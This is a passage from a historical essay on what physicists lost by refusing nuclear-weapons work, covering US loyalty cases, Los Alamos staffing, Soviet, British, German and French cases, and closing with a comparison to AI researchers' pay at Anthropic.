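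The official explanation is weaker than it looks, because Bronk was also president of Johns Hopkins University. According to the Academy's own history, he was not the virtually full-time president whom the chemist Joel Hildebrand had proposed. Hildebrand taught at Berkeley, where the chemists Wendell Latimer and Kenneth Pitzer strongly supported the hydrogen bomb, so a political motive is plausible. But Bronk had also run the Academy's research arm, the National Research Council, since 1946, and the Academy already paid part of his salary. Even members who did not care about the bomb had good reason to prefer someone who knew the organisation.

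If Conant's opposition to the bomb did decide the matter, it hurt his standing in only one place. In the same year Truman, who had overruled him about the bomb, appointed him chairman of the National Science Board, which set policy for the new National Science Foundation. In 1953 President Eisenhower sent him to Germany as high commissioner, and he later became ambassador there.

Conant was also safe from the accusations that ruined other scientists. The Harvard Crimson (1993), describing James Hershberg's biography of him, reports that in June 1948 he signed a statement that members of the Communist Party "should be excluded from employment as teachers".

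### Physicists punished for their politics

The physicists harmed most were those with Communist connections, many of whom had been Oppenheimer's students at Berkeley. The House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), which investigated alleged subversion, questioned most of them. The table lists the main cases.

| Physicist | Accusation | What the employer did | Where he worked next |
|---|---|---|---|
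| David Bohm | Communist activity at Berkeley; he refused to answer HUAC's questions | Princeton did not keep him | Brazil from 1951, then Israel and England |
| Frank Oppenheimer | Communist Party membership, which he admitted for 1937–41 | University of Minnesota removed him within an hour of his hearing | A cattle ranch in Colorado; university teaching about a decade later |
| Rossi Lomanitz | Communist activity at Berkeley; he refused to answer HUAC's questions | Fisk University withdrew his contract | Manual labour; university teaching about a decade later |
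| Joseph Weinberg | Passing atomic secrets to a Communist official | University of Minnesota removed him | No academic post for several years |
| Bernard Peters | Communist Party membership, which he denied | University of Rochester defended and promoted him | India from 1951, Denmark from 1959 |
| Philip Morrison | Past Communist Party membership, which he admitted | Cornell kept him but pressed him to limit his political activity | Cornell until 1964, then MIT |
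| Edward Condon | Being a weak link in atomic security | The Commerce Department cleared him, and he stayed as director of the National Bureau of Standards until 1951 | Head of research at Corning Glass Works, later university posts |

None of these men is known to have got into trouble for declining to work on the hydrogen bomb, and the dates make it unlikely. HUAC published its attack on Condon in March 1948 and questioned Weinberg, Bohm, Lomanitz, Peters and Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother, in the spring and summer of 1949. The dispute over the hydrogen bomb began months later. Only Morrison, whom a Senate subcommittee questioned in 1953, came under investigation after the dispute began.

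During the war, Lomanitz, Bohm and Peters could not get clearances for the bomb project because of their union and Communist activities, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *HUAC and the Manhattan Project* (2016). Frank Oppenheimer and Morrison had helped build the atomic bomb, and Condon had briefly been his friend Robert Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos.

Employers' decisions affected Bohm and Lomanitz more than the legal outcome did. Courts acquitted both of contempt of Congress, but neither got his job back. Lomanitz and his wife lived outside Oklahoma City in a one-room shack he had built from aircraft engine crates, without electricity or running water. Fisk, a black university in Tennessee, had been trying to build a graduate physics programme around Lomanitz, and its students asked the president, Charles Johnson, to keep it going. Lomanitz later said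 he could see Johnson's point of view, since Johnson, the university's first black president, had a chance to make it into something larger and could not risk opponents linking black Americans with communism.

Rochester, a richer university with a rather conservative president, took the opposite course and defended Peters. During the war Robert Oppenheimer had told a security officer that Peters was dangerous. He repeated this to HUAC in a closed session in June 1949, and a Rochester newspaper printed it. The American Institute of Physics' *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025) quotes the physicist Robert Marshak recalling that the university's president threatened to sue Oppenheimer unless he produced evidence or retracted. Bethe and Victor Weisskopf also wrote to Oppenheimer on Peters's behalf. Oppenheimer sent the local press a letter vouching for Peters's loyalty, though he still maintained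 that Peters had taken part in the Communist movement in Germany.

Condon's rank protected him too. *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang 2001) describes the HUAC report as the opening of what was then the most public Cold War attack on a scientist. The American Physical Society, the National Academy of Sciences and the American Association for the Advancement of Science all issued statements supporting him, and some 150 scientists sponsored a dinner for him. He left government for a senior job in industry, and had little need of his clearance when officials took it away in 1954. Fame made even J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, cautious with Albert Einstein. Hoover had agents collect derogatory information about Einstein for years, but he forbade them to interview anyone close to him and never made the results public.

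The shortage of physicists did not help Lomanitz, because university after university applied the same political test. Other physicists could refuse weapons work because they had good jobs elsewhere, but those jobs depended on passing that test, and a physicist who failed it could be left with almost no options.

### Suspicion of theorists, and checks on students and travellers

Theoretical physicists ran a higher political risk than other scholars. In *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War*, a lecture for MIT students, Kaiser (2007) counts more than a dozen cases against them between 1948 and 1954, all connected to Oppenheimer. He also finds that HUAC's hearings targeted theorists more often than chemists, historians, biologists, economists, philosophers or political scientists.

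The connection to Oppenheimer explains which individuals HUAC chose, but Kaiser thinks a change in the popular idea of an atomic secret also mattered. Until 1948 politicians and journalists mostly thought the secret lay in raw materials, factories and technicians' skill. That September HUAC claimed that a "Scientist X", whom it later identified as Weinberg, had given a Communist agent a complicated formula. The confession of Klaus Fuchs, himself a theorist, strengthened the idea that the secret was something a person could write down, which would mean that theorists held the most dangerous knowledge. In April 1951 the congressional atomic energy committee said theorists had "an almost diseased yearning to remold the world" in the image of their science.

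Kaiser's figure of more than a dozen cases is small compared with the roughly 6,600 physicists who answered the government's survey in 1951. It is larger relative to the number of theorists, and larger still relative to those with a left-wing past, whom nobody has counted. It also leaves out people who lost work without a public case. Los Alamos needed theorists most in 1950, so the government was trying to recruit from the group its politicians trusted least.

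Students faced political checks even if they did no weapons work. In 1949 newspapers reported that Hans Freistadt, a physics student at the University of North Carolina and an open Communist, held an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) fellowship. His case led Congress to require clearance for AEC fellows. A student who lost a fellowship under this rule could still look for a teaching or research assistantship.

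The State Department could also restrict a physicist's research by denying him a passport. Peters studied cosmic rays with balloons that he flew abroad, including in India, and his trouble getting permission to travel was a main reason he left a university that had stood by him. In 1952 the department refused a passport to Linus Pauling, the Caltech chemist, who had publicly criticised the hydrogen bomb and belonged to several left-wing organisations. Pauling kept his professorship. As with Oppenheimer, officials knew about both his opinions and his associations, and it is hard to say how much each influenced the decision.

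Foreign physicists had similar trouble entering the United States. In May 1954 the British theorist Paul Dirac, a Nobel laureate, said that the country had refused him a visa to visit Oppenheimer's institute. In a letter to the *New York Times*, three Princeton physicists called such a policy "organized cultural suicide". One of them, Milton White, had signed the February 1950 public statement about the hydrogen bomb, and another, John Wheeler, had tried harder than almost anyone to recruit physicists to build it.

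### Did refusal alone ever cost anyone a job?

No American physicist in these accounts lost a university job for turning down weapons work. Bethe refused to work on the hydrogen bomb and argued against it in public, and Feynman and Robert Wilson stayed out of weapons work altogether, without harm to their careers. Governments in other countries did remove eminent physicists, such as Pyotr Kapitsa and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, from their posts. The American physicists who suffered most had left-wing pasts and junior or insecure positions. Oppenheimer was an exception in being senior and secure, but he too had a left-wing past, and he had led opposition to the hydrogen bomb from inside the government.

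Refusing could make a physicist safer. To work at Los Alamos, he had to fill in clearance forms and let the FBI look into his friends, relatives and past opinions. A theorist who stayed at his university could usually avoid this. The AEC had no procedure for punishing someone who had no clearance and wanted none, and Oppenheimer's hearing took place only because he wanted to keep his clearance. For a physicist who had joined organisations later considered suspect, a quiet refusal may have been the safest choice, whatever he thought of the bomb. Refusing an assignment was riskier for staff at the weapons laboratories, because weapons work was their job.

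The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because historians learn about punishments mainly from hearings, indictments and newspaper stories, and a quiet refusal produced none of these. A department that passed over an instructor because a senior colleague resented his refusal had no reason to write that down, and the instructor might never have learned why. If he also had left-wing friends, anyone looking back would blame his politics. The story of Gian Carlo Wick's lost appointment at Pennsylvania survives because a graduate student remembered it. A young physicist's loss of a job for refusing to work on the bomb could easily have gone unrecorded.

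## Did the refusals slow the hydrogen bomb?

In a letter of October 1945 that Galison and Bernstein quote, Edward Teller told Enrico Fermi that physicists could delay a workable hydrogen bomb by a few years at most. The first hydrogen explosion came seven years later. By then Teller believed his colleagues had held the bomb back, and much of the dispute concerned how many theoretical physicists Los Alamos had and why it did not have more.

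### The theory division's numbers

The theoretical division at Los Alamos calculated whether a design would explode, and engineers could do little on the hydrogen bomb until the division had an answer. *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950* (Mark, 1974), by Carson Mark, who led the division, gives the number of theorists it had at the end of each year. The 1945 figure in the table comes from *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*.

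| Year | Theorists | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 35 | War ends |
| 1946 | 8 | Wartime staff leave |
| 1947 | 12 | Preparation for tests of new fission bombs |
| 1948 | 14 | Fission tests in the Pacific |
| 1949 | 22 | First Soviet test; debate over the Super |
| 1950 | 35 | Truman's decision; Korean War |
| 1951 | 45 | Workable design |

These totals leave out the division's supporting staff, such as the people who ran the calculating machines. They also overstate the effort on weapons. Mark estimated that the theorists spent about half their time on background studies, their own research and helping the rest of the laboratory.

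Staff numbers at Los Alamos fell most steeply in 1946, when hardly anyone was being asked to build a hydrogen bomb. Bethe compared the scientists who left with soldiers going home, and said few people at the time saw an obvious need for a large weapons effort in peacetime. The laboratory grew slowly afterward, partly because it could not house more staff and partly because its director, Norris Bradbury, had put fission bombs first. The armed forces made no formal request for a hydrogen bomb in the 1940s.

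The staff shortage also delayed fission bombs. According to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a former weapons designer recalled that Los Alamos had planned its first post-war test series of new designs for 1947 but postponed it to 1948 because it lacked staff. The theorists completed only one machine calculation of an implosion in 1946 and two in 1947.

Refusals on principle did not stop Los Alamos from filling its posts, even after January 1950, when opposition was at its height. Its theoretical division gained 13 theorists that year, its largest increase since the war, and ten more in 1951. The refusals did affect who came, and most of the recruits were at the start of their careers.

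### Who came instead

Teller had expected to rely on young scientists. In October 1949 he gave Bradbury a list of some 28 people to recruit, most of them still doctoral students, according to the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015). Fermi's name came first, and the list also included Richard Garwin, a 21-year-old who had just finished his doctorate at Chicago and whom Fermi considered the best student he had ever had.

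By May 1950 Teller was unhappy with the recruiting. He told a congressional staff member that most of the new employees were fresh PhDs and that only about a tenth were theoretical physicists. He thought a dozen good men could be worth as much as the rest of the 400 people the laboratory planned to hire within a year. Bradbury agreed that "we could use a Bethe or two" but said that such people did not come by the dozen.

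That summer Teller and John Wheeler reported that only about a dozen theorists were working on the hydrogen bomb and that the number of theorists at Los Alamos had fallen. Los Alamos' August report, *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), also mentions the "severe limits set by insufficient manpower". Mark's count for December shows a large rise. Both accounts may be right, because many of the recruits were due to arrive over the summer.

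Kenneth Ford named only three senior physicists who came to work on the bomb full-time: Teller, Wheeler and Lothar Nordheim of Duke University. Part-time consultants supplied much of the remaining experience. According to Mark's records, Fermi spent about six weeks a year at Los Alamos on average, and the mathematician John von Neumann about two months. Bethe spent about two months there each year from 1949 to 1951, and about eight months in 1952. Fermi and Bethe both did a good deal of work for the project, although they had opposed the Super in 1949 and were two of its best-known critics.

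Wheeler went to Los Alamos in March 1950 expecting to stay a year or two, but he soon concluded that the work would last much longer. In a recording for Web of Stories, an online collection of spoken memoirs, he said that physicists who would not move to New Mexico could mix defence work with their normal research at Princeton. Matterhorn B, the branch of the project he set up there, went from idea to operation in six months. Bradbury feared it would weaken Los Alamos, and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, thought Wheeler was abandoning the laboratory.

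Matterhorn B had six theorists at the end of 1951 and ten a year later, by Mark's count. A 1952 photograph of most of the team shows 15 scientists, only two of them over 30, and six support staff. The team calculated how the fusion fuel would burn, while Los Alamos worked on compressing the fuel and on the fission bomb that would ignite it. In *John Wheeler* (Ford 1994), an interview for the American Institute of Physics, Wheeler described the lesson he drew from the project: "Draw people into a career; don't draw people out of a career." A student could begin his career on a weapons project, while a professor had to interrupt his work to join one.

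Ford, for example, spent a year at Los Alamos and a year at Matterhorn B. He worked full-time on the bomb and did his own research at night and on weekends. In the second year he wrote the computer program that calculated the expected power of the Mike test, and he ran it overnight on a government computer in Washington. The program predicted 7 megatons, and the explosion released about 10.

Ford finished his dissertation in 1952–53 and reckoned that the weapons work had delayed it "by at most half a year". He had learned methods he could use in pure research and had worked alongside Fermi, Bethe and von Neumann. The warning he had received at Princeton about taking leave proved wrong in his case, and he went on to teach physics for most of his life. He had a supervisor on the project and a topic he could pursue in his spare time, so a student without them might have lost more.

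Teller left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1951 after a quarrel over when to hold the test and who should run the work. In December he told the General Advisory Committee that able scientists would join the hydrogen bomb programme if a new and more flexible laboratory ran it. The AEC established a new laboratory at Livermore in July 1952. Much of its early staff came from Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Its first director, Herbert York, was 30 and had finished his doctorate in 1949.

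Livermore gave the programme another way to recruit young physicists, but it opened too late to affect the first hydrogen bomb, Mike. Los Alamos had completed Mike's theoretical design in June 1952. In a September 1954 press statement, reprinted in Los Alamos Science (1983), Bradbury said that Los Alamos had developed every successful thermonuclear weapon to date.

### Teller's case and Bethe's case

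The two sides set out their arguments in secret memoranda in 1952, a few months before the Mike test. Teller wrote that the country had pursued the hydrogen bomb "at much too slow a rate" for seven years, and that the work had been too slow and too narrow even after Truman's decision. He believed that very few senior people had worked on it before 1950 and that more effort would have brought results sooner. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed Truman to approve the bomb, also believed the United States had started late. He later argued that the Soviet test of August 1953 came so early that the Soviets must have begun their programme well before the Americans. Bethe, who chaired the committee that analysed the Soviet results, replied that the device was not a true hydrogen bomb.

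*Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (Bethe, 1952) argued that the obstacle to the hydrogen bomb was its design. Teller's group had concluded by 1946 that a fission bomb could probably set off a self-sustaining reaction in liquid deuterium, with a modest amount of tritium to start it. Tritium fuses more easily than deuterium, but the United States had very little of it, and making more would have used reactor time needed for plutonium.

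In December 1949 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett began calculating by hand how much tritium the bomb would need. By the end of February they knew the amount they had assumed was far too small. That summer Ulam and Fermi found that the deuterium would probably not burn even if something ignited it. Bethe concluded that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong.

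Bethe attributed the design that replaced the original one to three pieces of luck. Los Alamos happened to choose, from several options for a 1951 test, one in which radiation compressed the fuel. Ulam separately proposed using a fission bomb to compress other material, to make fission weapons more economical. Teller then saw that strong compression would let a large mass of fusion fuel burn. Bethe thought that harder work would probably not have produced the invention sooner.

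Teller did not accept that the design was discovered by accident. He replied that it was a fairly small change to what people already knew in 1946, and that scientists had discussed compression by radiation at a Los Alamos conference that spring, which Bethe did not attend. If Teller was right, a larger group of able theorists might have found the design sooner.

Computers were another constraint. Mark pointed out that calculations for a fusion weapon were far larger than those for a fission bomb, and could not start until someone had calculated the fission explosion that ignited it. A standard implosion calculation took about three months in 1945, six weeks in 1950 and two days in 1952. Los Alamos and Matterhorn did nearly all the calculations for Mike between mid-1951 and mid-1952, on machines most of which had not existed two years earlier. Mark claimed that the bomb would have taken many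 more years without these machines, but not that it would have been impossible.

### Weighing the two accounts

Teller wanted a second laboratory, Bethe wanted to defend Los Alamos against him, and Mark and Bradbury were defending their own work. The dated records are therefore more useful than their accounts, and mostly support Bethe.

Some of the best evidence comes from Teller, who wrote in September 1947 that the decision on whether to put considerable effort into the Super or its main rival should wait about two years, until there were better tests and computers. Before 1951, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, he had also dismissed compression by radiation as unimportant. If the successful design was only a short step from the ideas of 1946, Teller was the person best placed to take that step, but he had not seen its value.

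Teller's claim about staff numbers was better supported than his claim about their effect. Mark found that the division had spent about as much time on fusion as on fission between 1946 and 1949, leaving aside calculations that served both. Bethe, who had testified in 1954 that only a small fraction of the theorists worked on fusion, corrected himself after seeing the figures. But half the time of a dozen or so people was still a small effort, and Bethe conceded that more theoretical work would have been welcome. He thought extra people would have concentrated on the original design and perhaps shown by late 1949 that it was a failure.

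Checking the tritium estimate earlier might have saved several months in 1950, and this is the most plausible way in which a shortage of theorists delayed the bomb. It is weak evidence that the refusals caused the delay, because most of the shortage before 1950 had other causes and Ulam needed only one assistant when he finally checked the estimate. A theorist such as Schwinger or Feynman might have found the new design earlier if he had been at Los Alamos in 1950, but nobody can show that he would have.

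More physicists could have saved little time after the spring of 1951, because Los Alamos tested Mike about 18 months after it had a workable design. In March 1952 the theorists found a serious problem that forced a major redesign, and Bethe judged that they finished it at the last moment compatible with a November test. Teller had wanted to test four to six months earlier, but Bethe thought that such a test would very probably have failed. More people could have made errors easier to catch. A refusal would probably have slowed the programme most at this stage, but Bethe, the most prominent refuser, had already returned and was at Los Alamos for much of that year.

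The refusals therefore probably delayed the first hydrogen bomb by a few months at most, and possibly not at all.

### Teachers who refused and students who joined

After the war, Bethe and other physicists went back to universities, where they trained the people whom Los Alamos later hired. Bethe wrote that the largest physics departments had about 50 graduate students before the war and 100 afterwards, with more than 200 in some places. He believed that Los Alamos could build up its staff after 1948 only because of this training.

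The research contracts that made it easy for a senior physicist to refuse weapons work also paid for his students' equipment and assistantships. Some of those students then took the jobs he had declined. Fermi called the hydrogen bomb evil in 1949, and his former student Garwin later played a central part in designing Mike.

The contracts were not solely responsible. The GI Bill paid tuition for many students who were veterans, and universities would have taught them anyway. Bethe also had a personal interest in the argument, since it presented his return to Cornell as a service to Los Alamos. But the timing is consistent with it, because someone who began graduate study in 1946 could have a doctorate by 1950, just as the laboratory started to expand.

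In March 1950 the AEC arranged for Gregory Breit, a physicist at Yale, to direct four or five senior graduate students part-time in unclassified studies of how nuclei, electrons and radiation interact. Los Alamos needed the results for its calculations, so the students could contribute to the hydrogen bomb without doing secret work.

The programme also needed very few people. Los Alamos and Matterhorn together had about 51 theorists at the end of 1951, fewer than one for every hundred physicists who answered that year's government survey. The 13 theorists Los Alamos gained in 1950 equalled about 3 per cent of that year's new physics doctorates. Even if most physicists refused, as Ford remembered, the project could fill its posts from the willing minority.

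Ford concluded from this and later weapons programmes that principled dissent cannot by itself stop a programme, even when most leading scientists think it unwise, because there are "always enough bright young people" drawn to the technical challenge. In his view, politicians and voters decide whether a weapon goes ahead. The history of the hydrogen bomb supports his conclusion, but that project had the president's backing, a new supply of trained physicists and, from 1951, a design that worked. Opponents might have found it easier to slow a project that lacked any one of these.

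## What happened to physicists who declined in other countries?

An American physicist who turned down weapons work could apply to dozens of universities and several research agencies. Other countries had fewer employers, and in the Soviet Union the government controlled all of them. If the number of employers explains why refusal did little harm to careers in the United States, it should have done more harm abroad.

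### Pyotr Kapitza and the Soviet bomb committee

Pyotr Kapitza had worked in Cambridge for 13 years when he visited the Soviet Union in 1934 and its government refused to let him return. It built the Institute for Physical Problems in Moscow for him and bought his Cambridge equipment. During the war he ran a government department that produced liquid oxygen for industry and the armed forces. In August 1945 Stalin set up a Special Committee to direct the atomic bomb project under Lavrenty Beria, who headed the secret police. Kapitza and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, were the only scientists among its nine members.

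Kapitza stayed on the committee for about four months. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) reconstructs the quarrel from his letters. In October he complained to Stalin that Beria was rude to scientists, and asked to leave his administrative posts. In November he criticised the project itself, calling for one plan under one leader and a quicker and cheaper route to the bomb. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score, and proposed that administrators' orders should need a scientist's signature. He wrote that he felt responsible for the work but had no power to do it his way. Stalin released him from the committee in December.

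In 1946 a commission reviewed his oxygen work and judged German equipment more economical, and in August the government removed him from the oxygen department and from his own institute. He also had to leave his Moscow home, which stood on the institute's grounds. His successor, Anatoly Aleksandrov, turned part of the institute over to bomb research. Aleksandrov had tried to decline the appointment. He recalled in his memoirs that he poured vodka on his clothes before meeting Beria, hoping to pass for a drunkard. Beria said he knew about the vodka and appointed him anyway.

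Kapitza kept his salary as a member of the Academy of Sciences and set up a small laboratory at his country house. He also held chairs at Moscow University until January 1950, because the Ministry of Higher Education was independent of the Academy. Kozhevnikov thinks he lost the last chair for missing the official celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, carried out the order to dismiss him and a year later privately asked another institute to hire him. Within weeks of Beria's fall from power in July 1953, the Academy gave the country laboratory official status, and in 1955 Kapitza became director of his old institute again. He won the Nobel Prize in 1978.

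Western readers first heard a simpler explanation for Kapitza's fall, that he had refused to work on nuclear weapons. JTA's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* gave this account, relaying the *New York Times*. The article was poorly informed, since it called Kapitza Jewish when he was not and came from a Russian noble family.

Kozhevnikov argues that Kapitza's request to resign was probably a bid for more control of the project. Writing as Kojevnikov in *Zwischen Ruhm und Verfolgung* (1997), he again calls the request probably rhetorical. Kapitza's son told PBS that his father and Beria were rivals. Kapitza's letter to Stalin contains no moral objection, but this proves little because he could hardly have risked one. However, he was offering ways to build the bomb faster, and when he later tried to regain favour he stressed the military value of his new research.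 His case is better evidence of what the Soviet state could take from a physicist than of how it treated conscientious refusal.

### Lev Landau, who took part for protection

Lev Landau headed the theory department at Kapitza's institute. The police arrested him in April 1938, after he helped write a leaflet against Stalin. He spent a year in prison before Kapitza secured his release by writing to the country's leaders and signing a guarantee for his conduct.

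After the war, Landau worked on the bomb. According to Kiselev's archival study *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), he made important contributions to reactor theory and to the calculations for the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. His group faced an especially hard problem with the first hydrogen design, called the Sloyka or "layer cake". According to a book excerpt in *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019), older methods would have taken years, and the government wanted an answer in months. The group had to keep its step-by-step calculation stable, because in an unstable one small errors grow until the answer has no connection with the physics. It found a method that worked, and the government made Landau a Hero of Socialist Labour.

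In private, Landau was much less enthusiastic. The KGB's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (1957), a report to the Communist Party leadership, drew on informers and listening devices. According to the report, Landau was determined in 1952 to do as little weapons work as possible, but thought anyone withdrawing from it had to do so very carefully. In January 1953 he told a friend that he would do only pure science if he were not Jewish. He described himself as "an educated slave" and said secret work gave him some influence, though he was falling behind in his own subject.

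Landau had good reason to want protection. In his memoir *Без ретуши* (*Without Retouching*), the physicist Ioffe (2004) recalls that in 1952, during an antisemitic campaign, the institute's party secretary tried to replace Landau with Vladimir Fock as head of theory. Stalin died before the plan succeeded.

According to Russian Life (2009), Landau left the project immediately after Stalin's death in March 1953, saying that he could now do so without fear. The break may have been less abrupt, since the KGB reported that in March 1955 an official in charge of nuclear projects asked Landau and Vitaly Ginzburg to discuss more secret work. Landau persuaded the official that he should not take part, and agreed to talk about the subject occasionally but did not intend to.

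KGB informers could have misreported Landau, and he may have exaggerated his idleness to friends. According to the KGB's own summary, he carried out specific tasks in good faith, which fits his awards better than quiet sabotage does. Still, the reports describe his motives consistently over several years, and he stopped when the danger had passed. He kept his post and won the Nobel Prize in 1962. The authorities did not let him travel abroad, which Garrett (2018), in *Lev Davidovich Landau (1908-68)*, attributes to his knowledge of atomic secrets. His weapons work therefore restricted his travel, although the KGB also worried that he would defect.

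A younger theorist, Andrei Sakharov, was freer to refuse at first. According to Gorelik's *The Metamorphosis of Andrei Sakharov* (2002), he twice turned down invitations to join the atomic project because pure physics excited him more. He joined in 1948, when the government assigned his research group to the hydrogen bomb. A year later Beria wanted him to move to the secret weapons bureau, and Sakharov did not think he could refuse.

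### Joseph Rotblat and the British programme

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Liverpool in 1939 to work with James Chadwick, and went to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said he had eased his conscience by reasoning that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one.

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* traces his departure to a dinner that March, at which General Groves remarked that the project's purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. But Rotblat stayed for another nine months or so. The summary of an interview held by Digital Commonwealth gives a reason that fits the timing better, that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. He had also learned that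 Germany had given up its own project. Groves's remark probably troubled him, and the news about Germany removed his reason for staying. Both explanations rest largely on what Rotblat said decades later.

American security officers treated Rotblat's departure as suspicious. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement, reports that they showed Chadwick a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of spying. It also reports that Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving and that his belongings vanished on the train journey. By his own account, he easily refuted the accusations because the agents had invented conversations on dates that could be checked, and the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless.

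Rotblat's career did not suffer. Liverpool put him in charge of its nuclear physics research in 1945. In 1950 he became professor of physics at St Bartholomew's Hospital Medical College in London, where he studied the effects of radiation on living things until he retired in 1976. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat says he chose to change fields so that he could decide how people used his work. He edited the journal *Physics in Medicine and Biology* and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash and received a knighthood in 1998.

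Rotblat thought that some colleagues with similar doubts stayed at Los Alamos because they feared for their careers, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. His own case is weak evidence that they were wrong, because his job was in another country, beyond General Groves's reach, and Chadwick supported him.

The British government decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. William Penney's weapons team was short of scientists for much of that time, mostly because of low government pay, secrecy, poor housing and competition from other employers. There is little sign that refusals on principle delayed the work. British university physicists could decline as quietly as most Americans did, because their universities were not part of the ministry that ran the bomb programme.

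### The eighteen of Göttingen

On 5 April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. His government wanted to equip the army with them. A week later eighteen leading nuclear scientists, among them Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, published a reply. They said that a tactical bomb could destroy a small city, and recommended that West Germany voluntarily give up nuclear weapons of every kind. They wrote that none of them would take any part in making, testing or using such weapons, and promised to keep helping with the peaceful use of atomic energy.

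The Göttingen declaration was the firmest collective refusal in any of these countries. The American signers of February 1950 had asked only for a pledge not to use the hydrogen bomb first.

Adenauer was angry and said publicly that the scientists lacked the knowledge to judge a question of foreign and military policy. His defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, reportedly called Hahn an old fool. But on 17 April Adenauer met several of the signers, and the two sides then issued a joint statement that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons and that the government therefore had no reason to ask the scientists to help develop them.

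No signer is known to have lost a post. Hahn remained president of the Max Planck Society, which ran many of the country's best research institutes, until 1960. Heisenberg moved his institute to Munich in 1958 and continued to direct it. Weizsäcker became a professor of philosophy at Hamburg in 1957, the year of the declaration.

Two circumstances limited the consequences for the signers. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, so nobody was offering the scientists the work they refused. Adenauer also had little power over their jobs, because university professors were civil servants of the regional states and the Max Planck Society governed itself. The federal government needed several of the signers for its new reactor programme. It could acquire nuclear-capable weapons without their consent, and in March 1958 parliament approved these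 for the army, with the warheads to remain in American custody.

### Frédéric Joliot-Curie's dismissal

Frédéric Joliot-Curie had shared a Nobel Prize in 1935 with his wife Irène for making new radioactive elements. He became the first scientific head of the French atomic energy commission, founded in 1945, and led the team that started France's first reactor in December 1948. He was also a Communist Party member. In March 1950 he launched the Stockholm Appeal, an international petition to ban atomic weapons, and in April he told a party congress that communist scientists would never give any of their knowledge for a war against the Soviet Union. Prime Minister Georges Bidault dismissed him on 28 April.

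Joliot-Curie refused to work on a bomb before France had an official bomb programme. He lost his job in 1950 over his remarks about the Soviet Union, since a government that was joining a Western alliance could not easily keep him in charge of its atomic research. A physicist who opposed the bomb but did not belong to the Communist Party might have kept the post. His successor, Francis Perrin, had misgivings about a French bomb and held the post until 1970.

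Joliot-Curie kept his laboratory at the Collège de France and the chair he had held there since 1937. He lost the commission's reactor, its staff and his influence over the country's atomic research. After Irène died in 1956, he took over her chair at the Sorbonne and the new nuclear physics laboratory they had planned at Orsay. He died in 1958, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

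### Who controlled posts, equipment and travel

| Physicist | Control of his posts | Control of his equipment | Freedom to travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapitza | Soviet government, through separate bodies | Academy of Sciences, apart from what he built at home | Could not return to Cambridge after 1934; visited Copenhagen in 1965 |
| Landau | Soviet government | Needed little | Could not go abroad after his weapons work |
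| Rotblat | University of Liverpool, then a London medical college | The same employers | American officials nearly blocked his departure |
| The Göttingen signers | Regional states, universities and the Max Planck Society | Mainly the same bodies, with some federal money | Free to travel |
| Joliot-Curie | Atomic commission for one post, Collège de France for the other | Reactor with the commission, other equipment with the Collège | Free to leave France, though Britain refused him entry in 1950 |

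Joliot-Curie and the German signers were protected because no single official could dismiss them from every post they might hold. Private employment alone does not explain the difference from the Soviet Union, since most French and German physicists worked for public bodies, as all Soviet ones did. Even in Moscow, a small division of authority helped for a while, because Kapitza kept his university chairs for more than three years after he lost his institute.

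A physicist who declined could lose his equipment more easily than his salary. Kapitza could no longer work with the liquid helium that had made him famous, so he turned to problems he could study at his country house, such as ball lightning and powerful microwaves. Theorists depended less on equipment, and Landau could have continued his own research almost anywhere he was safe.

An American physicist with a left-wing past could avoid an investigation by staying away from weapons work, but in the Soviet Union, Landau believed that as a Jewish scientist with a prison record he was safer doing it. Even a generous job offer elsewhere would not have freed him to decline, because he could not leave to take it and the government that wanted the bomb could also arrest him.

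## What pay and prospects does an AI researcher give up by declining to build superintelligence?

AI researchers who decline to build superintelligence give up mostly money, largely as equity, along with access to the compute that frontier AI companies own. Many employers want them. No government compels them to build superintelligence, so they can turn down the work without the dangers that Lev Landau faced in Moscow.

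### What the companies pay

The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) cites the company's updated prospectus for an average compensation cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that 5,300 employees cost more than $1.7 billion in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in stock. That is roughly $830,000 a year per person in stock and $450,000 in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

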